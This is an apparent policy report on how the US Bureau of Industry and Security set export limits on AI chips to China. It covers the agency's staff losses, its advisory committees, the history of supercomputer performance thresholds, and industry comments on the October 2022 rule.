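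The Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee reviewed BIS for 90 days in 2023. According to the Senate subcommittee, the House reviewers found "a severe lack of subject matter experts and linguists" working on China. A former official told them that BIS had one employee proficient in Mandarin while that official worked there. The reviewers also accused the agency of too often putting the commercial interests of individual companies before national security.

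These complaints describe different problems. BIS could have approved a bad sale by mistake if it had too few experts on China. But if it put a company's sales first, it could have approved the sale knowing what was wrong with it, and hiring more experts would not have helped. The reviewers may have been right about both, but the staffing shortage is much easier to establish than the motive.

### Who designed the October 2022 controls

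The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy, interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025 for a history of the controls. By their account, much of the thinking behind the controls began outside BIS and outside the government.

One source was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. Its 750-page report in 2021 called for export controls on China. Chris McGuire led the commission's research. Another source was CSET, the Georgetown research center then led by Jason Matheny. Its researchers Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had co-written reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and the machines that make them. By 2021 all five men had joined the Biden administration, where they and other CSET alumni worked at the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science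 office.

Officials had instructions to work on controls for chipmaking equipment from as early as the presidential transition, and they extended that plan to AI chips. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls, who secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get the H100, which Nvidia was about to put into full production.

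BIS had the legal authority, so the plan had to become a BIS regulation. A former Commerce official said that the planners took the existing legal framework and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Officials had learned how to do this partly from an earlier mistake, which they didn't need a company to explain to them. When the first Trump administration restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, suppliers reasoned that goods not shipped from the United States weren't American exports, and they kept selling. In 2020 the administration responded with a rule covering foreign-made products that relied on American technology. The 2022 controls used the same kind of rule.

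Thea Kendler, who ran Export Administration, presented the new rule to industry that October. *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* (Kendler, 2022) took the rationale from a speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and from the AI commission's report. Kendler said that BIS had written the measures to cover only "the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today". Officials needed little more than the A100's data sheet to set that scope.

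The government had a source independent of Nvidia for the main decisions. Researchers who later took office had argued that China depended on foreign AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and that Washington could cut off the supply. Nvidia was unlikely to have offered that advice, and The Wire China reports that the controls caught the company off guard.

The planners were less well equipped to choose the numbers. They were mostly policy researchers, but had to predict how Nvidia would redesign its chips and how Chinese programmers would cope with slower ones. Nvidia had a legal replacement in production by the time the rule came out. The Energy Department's national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and their engineers could probably have measured how much a slower interconnect would delay training an AI model. The Wire China's account mentions no such test.

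Within a week, Kendler had received more than 100 questions from companies about the rule. One asked whether BIS had a technical contact who could clarify its new and undefined terms. She suggested sending a written comment to an email address in the rule's introduction. This doesn't prove much, since any large regulation produces questions, and she also promised written answers. But BIS was learning from the companies that had to comply where some of the rule's terms were unclear.

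Kendler later told The Wire China, "We did the best we could with the information we had." She said BIS had to keep updating the controls because the information changed over time.

The 2023 revision shows why the other departments mattered. Officials argued for months about how powerful a chip Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. According to one person cited by The Wire China, Commerce proposed allowing a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and Defense, Energy, State and the White House rejected the idea. Raimondo, who then led Commerce, did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

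If that account is accurate, ignorance can't explain the proposal. By then the A800 had been on sale for months, and the rule that BIS eventually issued described such chips as nearly comparable to the banned ones for training. Commerce would have been choosing how much trade to permit. The account also supports the House reviewers' complaint better than anything in the A800's original approval does, though it comes from a single unnamed source and the proposal failed.

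Companies could gain influence by cooperating with officials. Makers of chipmaking equipment cooperated enough to persuade many officials that "smart, targeted regulations" were possible, one person familiar with the talks told The Wire China. The equipment makers continued to do a great deal of business in China. Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn", according to a former senior Commerce official, who thought a different approach might have given the company more say over where the line went. On this evidence, officials were open to technical advice about the limits, and Nvidia wasted some of its information advantage by arguing against any.

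### Departures in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the government had lost much of the expertise it had relied on in 2022. In April of that year President Trump fired David Feith, whom he had appointed months earlier to run technology and national security at the NSC. The administration later closed Feith's directorate, which had played a key part in designing the Biden controls. In July the State Department closed an office that helped coordinate chip and AI policy. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," a former official told The Wire China. A State Department spokesperson said the reorganization had streamlined decisions without compromising core capabilities.

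These closures probably mattered at least as much as the losses at BIS, because officials with no ties to Nvidia had planned the original controls at the NSC. The NSC kept some ability to write rules, and it wrote the November 2026 rule with the Treasury. But that rule depends heavily on who is using the computing power, so writing it took less knowledge of chip design than a new performance formula would have.

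By mid-2025, BIS had also lost experienced people, including senior engineers, division directors and top experts on the regulations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025). The Wire China reported that 30% or more of the staff who worked on export policy and license applications had left. An April 2026 Bloomberg investigation, republished by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left. Bloomberg's figure is probably more reliable because its reporters checked LinkedIn profiles and the agency's website as well as interviewing people.

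The staff losses at BIS were concentrated among people who would be hard to replace. Only two of Export Administration's 12 most senior posts had been held by the same person since the start of 2025. Nine of the departing senior officials had been at BIS for a decade or more. The director responsible for semiconductor licensing left, as did at least 15 licensing officers and several engineers and senior advisers.

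BIS as a whole had lost 101 employees since 2024, according to federal personnel data. GAO counted 585 positions in 2024, 52 of them vacant, so BIS's staff fell from about 533 to about 432. Its budget rose over the same period, reaching $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Most of the new money was for enforcement. In a Senate Banking Committee letter (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, collected the latest licensing figures and asked Commerce to explain them.

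| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $163 million (fiscal 2022, with Ukraine money) | $235 million (fiscal 2026) | GAO, Mondaq |
| Employees | About 533 (2024) | About 432 (April 2026) | Calculated from GAO and TTNews |
| License applications processed | 37,943 (2023) | 30,500 (2025) | GAO, Senate Banking Committee |
| Average processing time | 38 days (2023) | 62 days (2025) | Senate Banking Committee |

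The new licensing process might make BIS more dependent on companies, though slower licensing does not do so by itself. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, according to several people who spoke to Bloomberg. His predecessors had rarely involved themselves in individual applications. When companies complained about delays, he reportedly told them to call him to get a license approved. A company that can call him with a good argument is in a strong position if the engineer who would have tested that argument has left.

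Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025) cites sources who said that BIS had stifled communication with industry representatives under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. More than a year later, Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, still described Commerce as engaging less with industry. That could make BIS more independent, but it leaves officials with fewer ways to learn how a product works. Less contact would do the least harm to companies whose chief executives can reach the White House.

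Commerce declined to comment to Bloomberg, and BIS, Commerce and the White House did not respond to The Wire China. A person familiar with the agency's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked, and that closer control by the leadership had not caused a backlog. The person attributed the drop in processed licenses partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. Those are reasonable explanations for part of the drop, but they do less to explain why chip companies reported waiting an average of 76 days for licenses in the first half of 2025, since the shutdown came in the fall.

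The White House told Bloomberg that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" sensitive decisions were over. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, made the same case to Congress, testifying that BIS had raised its penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that before the administration took office too many businesses had treated export controls as a cost of doing business. The fines are strong evidence that BIS could still punish companies. Former officials dispute whether it did so in cases involving Nvidia's chips. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported that Commerce investigators had turned to the FBI because smuggling cases were dying inside the department.

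### Too weak to check, or strong enough to ignore industry?

BIS seems to have been unable to check what companies told it. The unit that wrote the chip rules stayed the same size for a decade while its license applications rose by half. Its officers compared spreadsheets by hand, and nobody outside the agency could say how many engineers it had. Its errors are consistent with that. BIS knew the specifications of the A800, and later the H20, but allowed sales of chips that were more useful than its limits implied. Chip designers were well placed to warn the agency but had strong reasons not to.

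But the same agency imposed some of the most expensive trade restrictions an American technology company has faced. In 2022 it acted without asking Nvidia's permission and adopted a presumption that it would deny licenses. A year later it banned the chips that Nvidia had designed to comply, which it would not have done if it took its technical opinions from Nvidia. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%, according to The Wire China.

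Both descriptions can be accurate, because deciding to restrict AI chips took much less engineering knowledge than choosing the limits. The White House could make the first decision with its own advisers. To choose the limits, officials had to predict how engineers would behave, and they predicted badly.

The planners appear to have set the 2022 interconnect limit with too little knowledge, so "dependence" may be the wrong word for what happened. There is no public evidence that Nvidia suggested the limit or misled anyone about it. Asking Nvidia more questions might have produced a better rule if someone in the government could have judged the answers, or a rule even more convenient for Nvidia if no one could. By 2026, the government had fewer people able to judge such answers.

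### Attempts to add expertise

In its fiscal 2027 budget request, BIS asked for $11.7 million to add 38 positions for specialized engineers and technical experts. Kessler told Congress that they would support enforcement by making the technical assessments on which cases rest. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* adds that they would serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases. They could presumably advise on new thresholds too, but BIS did not describe that as part of their job.

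The same request includes 290 more enforcement agents. Lutnick argued that the agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That argument doesn't apply to an engineer who spots the next H20 before it ships, because a well-chosen limit brings in no money.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also doesn't always get the budget it requests. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) sought $303 million, and the agency received $235 million. A few months before that request, the White House budget office had withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for BIS, about 10.5% of its budget. Senators objected, including the Republican chair of the Appropriations Committee, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

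Congress had given BIS one fairly quick way to add people through the 2022 Ukraine funding, which let it hire temporary staff without the usual federal hiring procedures. BIS created 57 temporary positions this way and later moved 56 of them into vacant permanent posts. Thirty of those were in Export Administration, where they filled gaps without making the unit bigger.

BIS estimated in 2024 that modernizing its computer systems would cost $100 million. It requested $3.5 million for 2025 to begin the work, but Congress held the agency's funding at the previous year's level.

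Testing by outside laboratories has advanced the most, since the January 2026 rule requires an independent check of a chip's capabilities for sales to China. The check guards against false specifications, but nobody seriously disputed those of the A800 or the H20. A more useful test would run real AI models on clusters of the proposed chip and compare the results with those from a restricted chip. The national laboratories are well suited to this work, but the 2026 rule does not require it.

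The Senate subcommittee proposed that BIS require regular independent reviews of chipmakers' compliance programs, similar to those that anti-money-laundering law requires of businesses that transfer money. BIS could do the reviews itself or make companies arrange them. The subcommittee also called for larger fines, the recommendation BIS has most visibly taken up.

BIS has used paid consultants before. In 2021 Deloitte assessed how to organize and staff BIS's new office for communications technology, but the study did not cover export licensing or enforcement. In 2025 GAO recommended that BIS work out the whole agency's staffing needs in a long-term plan, and Commerce agreed. Experienced staff were already leaving at the time.

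BIS gets outside technical advice on where to set controls from its technical advisory committees, whose members come from industry, universities and government. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a bill that would create more of these committees as part of an overhaul of licensing. Committees are a cheap way to get expertise, but many of the experts work for companies that BIS regulates.

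## Industry experts on the agency's advisory committees

The rules let any firm discuss export controls with Commerce directly, so companies don't need a technical advisory committee to reach BIS. But the committees, unlike private calls, have charters, membership lists and minutes. One of them also advised BIS on a very similar problem, the limits the government set in the 1990s and 2000s on exports of powerful computers, based on their calculated speed. Auditors examined how officials chose those thresholds.

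### How a committee works

BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730* lets any company that makes controlled products ask the Commerce Secretary to set up an advisory committee. The company has to show that a "substantial segment" of its industry wants one, and three producers that together account for 30% of US output by value are enough, so Nvidia, AMD and Intel could ask for one on AI chips. If Commerce agrees that the products are hard to evaluate for technical reasons, BIS has to create the committee and use it.

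This procedure comes from the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress repealed most of that law in 2018 but kept its regulations in force. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, a general law on outside advisers, also applies. Commerce has interpreted the requirement for a written request generously. When it created a committee on emerging technology in 2008, it counted an earlier advisory committee's report as the industry's request, according to the Federal Register's *Establishment of the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee* (2008).

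Commerce picks the industry members from a list of nominees and tries to balance large and small firms, regions and product lines. Members may serve for four years in a row, and they lose their seats if they miss four consecutive meetings. Each committee elects its own chair. The computing committee, ISTAC, may have up to 60 members, but BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2025) puts its annual cost at $53,182, including about a third of one employee's time. The government doesn't pay members or cover their travel, so their employers presumably bear most of the cost of their participation.

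Members from companies also officially speak for their employers, so their advice need not be neutral. The charters make them "representatives" rather than special government employees, who are temporary officials subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) describes the job as presenting "the views and interests of an entity, organization, or industry".

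Committees normally meet about four times a year. A BIS employee approves the agenda, attends each meeting and can end it. The public may attend the open part and submit written statements, but Commerce can close the rest. For a June 2026 meeting, BIS closed the part about "pre-decisional changes" to the list of controlled products. Members must be able to qualify for a Secret clearance and must keep their deliberations confidential.

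A committee's recommendation goes to the assistant secretary for Export Administration, and then to the under secretary who runs BIS. They can adopt it, change it or ignore it, and neither the regulation nor the charters require them to reply. The chair summarizes the year's recommendations in an annual report. Even a complete set of these reports would show only what members advised, not why BIS did or didn't follow it.

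### Who the members are

BIS had six technical advisory committees in 2025, according to its *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* web page. The Information Systems committee, ISTAC, covered electronics, computers and telecommunications, so AI chips fell under it. The Emerging Technology committee, ETTAC, looked at technologies that might develop over the next five or ten years. The other four dealt with materials, sensors, transportation, and the regulations.

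BIS's web page for its Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC) listed ten members in March 2026. Six worked at universities, and the others at General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Qualcomm and Applied Materials. Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had nobody on the list. Qualcomm's member was a senior vice president whose responsibilities included data center technology, so at least one member's employer had a direct interest in AI chip rules.

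In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay BIS about $252 million over allegations that it had re-exported equipment without licenses, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The penalty was the largest the law allowed. One of the company's vice presidents was advising BIS around the time of the fine, but the advisory seat evidently did not lead to leniency.

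ISTAC's membership matters more for AI chips, but BIS disclosed less about it. In March 2026, BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)* page showed only "Coming soon" under the heading for members. BIS had named the materials committee's members, so it had no general policy of keeping members secret.

Because of the four-year limit, the industry members on the ETTAC list had probably joined no earlier than March 2022, by which time President Biden had already approved the chip controls. The list doesn't show whether Nvidia or a cloud company had an employee on ETTAC before then, or on ISTAC at any time.

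Each committee's minutes must record who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded, and BIS keeps an archive of minutes online. But the usual exemptions for secrets limit public access to ISTAC's papers, and Congress exempted ETTAC from several of the general rules on open meetings and records. Members would discuss the level of a future chip limit in a closed session, so outsiders are least likely to see that part of the record.

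### How the government set supercomputer limits

The old limits on computers used a measure called MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In the early 1990s the government defined a supercomputer as anything above 195 MTOPS, a level that many ordinary PCs passed within the decade. The White House kept raising the limits. For computers sold to China, these were the main steps from 1996:

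| Date | Limit | Main basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | A Stanford University study |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Industry forecasts for the next few months |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | A forecast of machines with 32 processors |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) | A working group of officials and industry representatives |

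Commerce and Defense had commissioned the Stanford study. Its researchers gathered market information from computer companies and concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common to control, and that 7,000-MTOPS machines would be by 1997. In 1998 GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence or analysis to support this conclusion. The researchers were also supposed to assess how countries such as China could use the computers militarily, but they did not. The study's main author told GAO that the government lacked the necessary data.

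GAO then found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the foreign market, and that computers above 2,000 MTOPS weren't readily available to China from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information about how countries of concern could use such computers to design nuclear weapons, but Commerce told GAO that this information played no part in the decision. License approvals fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997.

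Commerce called the earlier policy "a relic of the Cold War" and argued that many military projects did not depend mainly on computing power. When GAO asked for the research behind that argument, Commerce could point only to the Stanford study. The government relied on industry information here partly by choice, because its own laboratories could have checked it.

ISTAC's advice held up better. In May 1999 it reported that people had linked ordinary computers into clusters with a performance of about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the limit for civilian buyers in China. This finding gave the industry a good argument for looser limits, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed it in February 2000. ISTAC also warned that measuring performance in MTOPS would lead BIS to treat equally capable computers differently. It examined three replacements for the measure, but GAO found that none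 would solve the problem of clusters.

The White House mentioned clusters in its reports to Congress in 2000 but did not use them to set the limit. It relied on what manufacturers expected to sell. They were planning a computer with eight processors and a performance of 26,000 MTOPS for early 2001, and the new limit of 28,000 was just above it. (In 2022 BIS did the opposite, setting its limits low enough to restrict a chip already on sale.)

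The 2002 increase relied on a forecast that computers with 32 Itanium processors would soon be widely available. GAO later found that only one of the ten companies it surveyed had such a machine. GAO called the decision analytically weak, partly because of "inadequate information provided by the computer industry", as IT World Canada reported.

### Adjusted peak performance

Commerce convened a panel of experts in 2004 to find a better measure. The result was adjusted peak performance, which BIS adopted in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). It counts only double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64-bit numbers and is common in scientific computing:

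Adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of double-precision operations per second

A computer's score, in weighted teraflops, is its speed multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which can work on a whole list of numbers at once, or by 0.3 for other types. A computer with 500 ordinary processors, each capable of 5 billion double-precision operations per second, can do 2.5 trillion per second in total, so it scores 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, exactly the 2006 limit. A vector computer with the same total speed would score 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, three times the limit. Officials gave vector processors the higher weight because vector machines had performed much better on a range of real applications than their peak speed implied.

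This time the government checked the industry's information against its own. Defense and Energy had reviewed benchmark tests, and the working group studied 94 computers that US agencies used for military and nuclear research. It also compared its results with a public list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. But GAO wrote in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that it could not determine why the group chose 0.75, because officials had not documented the steps. Since the 2002 increase, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, all but one of them could go to countries such as China without a license.

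ISTAC helped write the instructions for calculating the score, according to BIS's *High Performance Computer Export Controls*. The government kept using the score but had raised its limit again by 2016, as BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* shows.

Before the 2006 decision, officials considered a formula that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, which later proved important for the H20 and the A800. They rejected such alternatives because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. An agency that tries to rely less on companies' data may therefore end up with a cruder measure. Officials also left out arithmetic on shorter numbers because it made ordinary processors look too powerful. AI chips do most of their work on shorter numbers, which is why BIS needed TPP.

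### The committees and the AI chip rules

Former officials say the October 2022 rule came largely from White House planners and surprised Nvidia. This is weak evidence that BIS did not work out the rule with industry advisers, because a committee member who heard about it in a closed session would have had to keep it confidential. BIS also did not name a committee among its sources for the 2023 revision.

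ISTAC did not meet in 2025 before the government restricted the H20. BIS canceled the committee's February meeting and scheduled the next for April 23 and 24, two weeks after the restriction. Officials could still have asked individual members about the chip, or raised it with the committee in 2024.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group for American chipmakers, complained that the committees were not enough. At a committee meeting in December 2023, the association's Mary Thornton said uncertainty about future controls was the highest it had ever been. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at ‘All Time High,’ Chip Industry Official Says* reported that she said BIS might share some of its plans with the committees, but that many members were "compliance-oriented folks" who didn't always know their companies' long-term business plans or industry trends.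 She wanted BIS to consult the industry in other ways too, and to publish new controls as proposed rules before they took effect.

Thornton's complaint was partly self-interested, since she was asking for more access on behalf of companies that wanted looser rules, but her description of the members is still useful. A compliance lawyer can explain why a definition is unclear, but may not know that the company's designers could keep a chip's memory fast while cutting its TPP. The designers would know, but they work for a company that hopes to sell the chip. If Thornton was right about the membership, BIS could have consulted ISTAC at length and still failed to anticipate the H20.

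She also said that companies shouldn't have to "interpret the spirit of the law". That same month, Raimondo warned them not to redesign chips around the limits. Thornton's preference for clear numbers is reasonable for a business that plans years ahead, but Nvidia had designed the A800 around such numbers.

### Shorter sessions and canceled meetings

In 2025 BIS restricted the committees' public sessions. It told some members that most sessions would last 15 minutes and be online only, and that officials would need senior leaders' approval to give updates, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns*. But five sessions in a row lasted less than a minute each, with the public muted, and the one on September 9 lasted 36 seconds. As recently as June, sessions had lasted for hours.

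People in the industry traced the change to that June, when a BIS employee said at a public session that the agency was working on a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The agency's leaders had reasons to avoid such disclosures, because the US was negotiating a trade deal with China and advance notice of a rule can give buyers time to stock up. But several former officials questioned whether muting the public was consistent with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, especially since BIS's meeting notices still invited people to speak. BIS did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

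Accounts differ on how much BIS lost without the open sessions. Matthew Borman, who worked there for more than three decades and is now a trade lawyer, said the sessions let officials hear from people outside the committees and let companies ask about compliance. Another former official recalled useful suggestions from two freight forwarders who had dialed in. But Felice Laird, a trade compliance consultant who had spoken at the sessions, doubted they had much effect. Senior leaders rarely came, and she never got a response after urging BIS to replace or formally revoke the diffusion rule. If Laird is right, BIS gave up more a way to explain its rules than a source of technical advice. The closed sessions, where members discuss possible changes to the controls, could in principle continue as before.

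BIS canceled all seven advisory committee meetings scheduled from October through December 2025. The government shutdown probably caused most of the cancellations, but the last meeting was scheduled for December 9, almost four weeks after the shutdown ended.

BIS later allowed some public access again. People could attend the open session of ETTAC's June 2, 2026 meeting in person and speak if time allowed (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The closed session ran from about 9:30 a.m. until as late as 4:00 p.m., according to PolicyRisk's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* (2026). Two years earlier, ETTAC had scheduled its open and closed sessions on separate days, according to the trade newsletter WTTL (2024).

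By November 2026, BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page no longer listed ISTAC, although the committee's charter was due to run until June 2027. BIS gave no reason there for the change. The page listed only ETTAC and a new committee on deregulation and simplification. Neither was devoted to computing, though a major new rule on AI chips took effect that month. The page listed no upcoming meetings, and BIS's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)* page had only "Coming soon" in the space for members' names.

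### Expert advice and conflicts of interest

A committee's best members may know what next year's chips will do, and their employers will make more money if those chips fall below the limit. Rivals on the same committee can check some of each other's claims. An AMD engineer, for instance, has good reason to point out a mistake that favors Nvidia. But rivals don't provide that check when the whole industry wants the same answer, as when computer makers wanted higher limits in the 1990s. Professors have less at stake, though one of ETTAC's university members was also a company's chief technology officer.

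The supercomputer record suggests that industry advice is more reliable on how to measure a computer than on where to set the limit. ISTAC was right that MTOPS was out of date and that clusters had overtaken the limits, and government scientists could confirm both. The forecast about Itanium machines was wrong, and officials had no easy way to check it. Committee advice to BIS in 2022 on how to test the effect of slower interconnects would have been useful even if every member wanted to sell the A800, as long as a national laboratory ran the test.

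The *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would change who advises BIS. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 8284 in April 2026. It would require eight advisory committees, including one on computing that covers semiconductors and AI. Each would have equal numbers of industry specialists, national security experts and academics, all bound by nondisclosure agreements. The committees would advise on technical limits and on whether existing controls achieve their purpose, and would send Congress an annual assessment. BIS would also have to give two congressional committees the minutes of every meeting within 30 days.

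Dividing the seats into equal thirds would put industry in the minority, and Congress could see from the minutes what members had advised in closed sessions. That would make it much easier to tell later whether BIS had checked a company's claim or simply accepted it. But the bill wouldn't give BIS more engineers, and national security experts who can't judge a claim about memory bandwidth might defer to the person from the chip company.

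In June McCaul offered a revised version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to a larger bill. It kept the eight committees and the annual assessments but dropped the requirements that the three groups hold equal shares of the seats and that minutes be sent to Congress. Each committee would still need members from all three groups, but the Commerce Secretary could, for example, appoint two professors, two retired generals and a dozen chip executives.

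## Written comments and what they changed

The Commerce Secretary decides who sits on an advisory committee, but anyone can send BIS a written comment on a rule. BIS replied point by point to the comments on the October 2022 rule, so the comments and replies are the fullest public record of what industry asked for and what it got. Companies pointed out many mistakes that made the rule hard to follow, and BIS fixed a good number of them. But BIS's summary of the comments includes none about the mistake that had helped Nvidia most, the interconnect limit that let it sell the A800.

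### Commenting on a rule already in force

Companies can ask an agency to correct errors in a draft rule before they have to comply, but they must obey an interim final rule while they wait for a response. Their comments on an interim final rule are in effect requests for an amendment, and in 2022 BIS set itself no deadline for answering them.

Comments on the 2022 rule were due by December 12, but BIS extended the deadline to January 31, 2023, partly so that commenters could benefit from its public briefings. BIS replied to the comments in October 2023, and the revised rule took effect on November 17, so companies worked under most of the original wording for more than 13 months. That was a long wait for any company unsure whether its product needed a license, but Nvidia profited from it because it could sell the A800 and H800.

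Commenters could keep business secrets out of the public file if they cited a legal basis and also submitted a version without the secrets. A chip designer could therefore tell BIS about an unannounced product without alerting its rivals, but the rivals had no chance to correct what it said.

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers "emerging and foundational" technologies, requires notice and comment before a control takes effect. In the part of the 2022 rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS wrote that it would not use that procedure because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions. For the chips themselves, BIS cited "immediate concerns" about what China intended to do with them.

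American chipmakers thought BIS had skipped the procedure Congress designed for such cases. Their main trade group pointed out that in 2018 BIS had listed "AI chipsets" among the technologies it was studying for control under section 1758. BIS had collected comments then, and its officials later told auditors that they had used them in preparing the 2022 rule. But those comments predated the A100, so they can't have helped BIS much in choosing a limit to fit that chip.

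### Who wrote in

The docket for the 2022 rule, BIS-2022-0025, shows 49 comments. BIS treated 43 of them as responsive and sorted their contents into 78 topics. It did not name the commenters in its replies, though it identified one as a member of Congress passing on a constituent's complaint. Others evidently wrote on behalf of universities and logistics firms. One of the broader business groups was the US-China Business Council, which represented nearly 280 American companies, according to its *USCBC Comments Regarding Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

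The Semiconductor Industry Association's 17-page letter, *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023), is the most useful one for understanding the chip companies. The association's members accounted for more than 99% of the US semiconductor industry's revenue, so they must have included Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The letter is therefore a good guide to what the three were willing to request together. BIS's replies don't show whether any of them also wrote separately, or asked for something the others would have opposed.

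The association asked BIS whether the two 2022 chip limits would stay fixed, and warned that laptops, phones and even cars might eventually exceed them. It did not ask BIS to raise either limit. It also asked what could overcome the presumption that BIS would deny a license, and whether proof of a purely civilian use, such as healthcare, gaming or online shopping, would be enough.

Much of the rest was about planning and paperwork. The association wanted BIS to publish major rules as proposals and to give companies time to prepare before new rules took effect. It asked for a list of the Chinese chip plants covered by the controls, since a supplier several steps removed from a plant may not know where its goods end up. It also offered to collect economic data from its members and remove their names, saying the government had no such data.

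At least ten of BIS's 78 topics closely follow the wording of this letter. In one, the association argued that BIS should consult industry first because the government did not fully understand many aspects of commercial supply chains, technologies and economics. BIS did not dispute the claim about the government's understanding, but replied that the association had misdescribed the agency's past practice, which was usually to issue rules without proposing them first.

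### What BIS accepted and refused

BIS did not list ISTAC, its advisory committee on computing, among its sources for the 2023 revision, but according to its replies to individual comments, the committee played a large part in the work. BIS consulted its committees before issuing the 2022 rule and afterwards "engaged extensively" with them to revise the control parameters for AI chips. ISTAC worked closely with BIS on the new definition of computing performance. They considered writing a practical guide to the old calculation but decided to simplify the calculation instead.

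According to GAO's December 2024 audit, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, BIS officials said they had also received technical assistance from Energy Department experts on advanced chips. BIS could therefore check the industry's claims with experts inside the government. Neither BIS nor the Energy Department has described what those experts advised or whether they tested the effect of a slower interconnect.

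The table lists some of the main requests. The one about civilian uses comes from the association's letter and the others from BIS's summary.

| Request | BIS's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define the "operations" that count toward a chip's performance | Agreed that the measure was ambiguous | TPP, with a stated formula, replaced the old measure |
| Replace a catch-all for any product as powerful as a restricted chip | Agreed that it was burdensome | Separate entries in nine named product categories |
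| Remove an extra control on technology for AI computers | Agreed that it was unintentional | BIS removed it |
| Exclude published research from the limits on Americans' support for Chinese chip plants | Agreed | An explicit exemption |
| Say whether gaming or another civilian use could justify a license | No direct reply | Chips not meant for data centers are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, and more powerful ones can use a notice procedure |
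| Exempt computers that contain a single restricted chip | Refused, because buyers could use them to get around the rule | No change |
| Allow unlicensed repairs and spare parts for goods sold before October 7, 2022 | Refused, because BIS no longer supported their use in advanced Chinese chip plants and supercomputers | No change |
| Narrow the controls on foreign-made goods to products that already need a license for China | Refused, because less sensitive goods can also serve advanced uses | No change |

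BIS also rejected some of the industry's broader arguments. One commenter wrote that companies' sophisticated compliance programs should reduce the need for more controls. BIS answered that such programs help companies follow the rules as written but can't replace them. Another commenter wanted BIS to delete the phrase "specially designed" from its product descriptions, citing a 1951 principle from the Cold War body that coordinated Western export controls. BIS noted that the body had been defunct since 1994.

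### Corrections and concessions

Most of the requests that BIS accepted were about errors or unclear wording. For example, BIS had meant to restrict technology for AI computers on one legal ground, but the text also applied a second, which created new license requirements for every country except Canada. Removing the second ground did not allow Nvidia to sell any more chips to China.

The catch-all was also hard to apply, because companies sort their products by category number and their shipping software uses that number to decide whether a sale needs a license. The 2022 rule required them to find products in other categories that were as powerful as a restricted chip, but the numbers didn't identify those products. The new entries let companies program their software to recognize these products, which still needed licenses.

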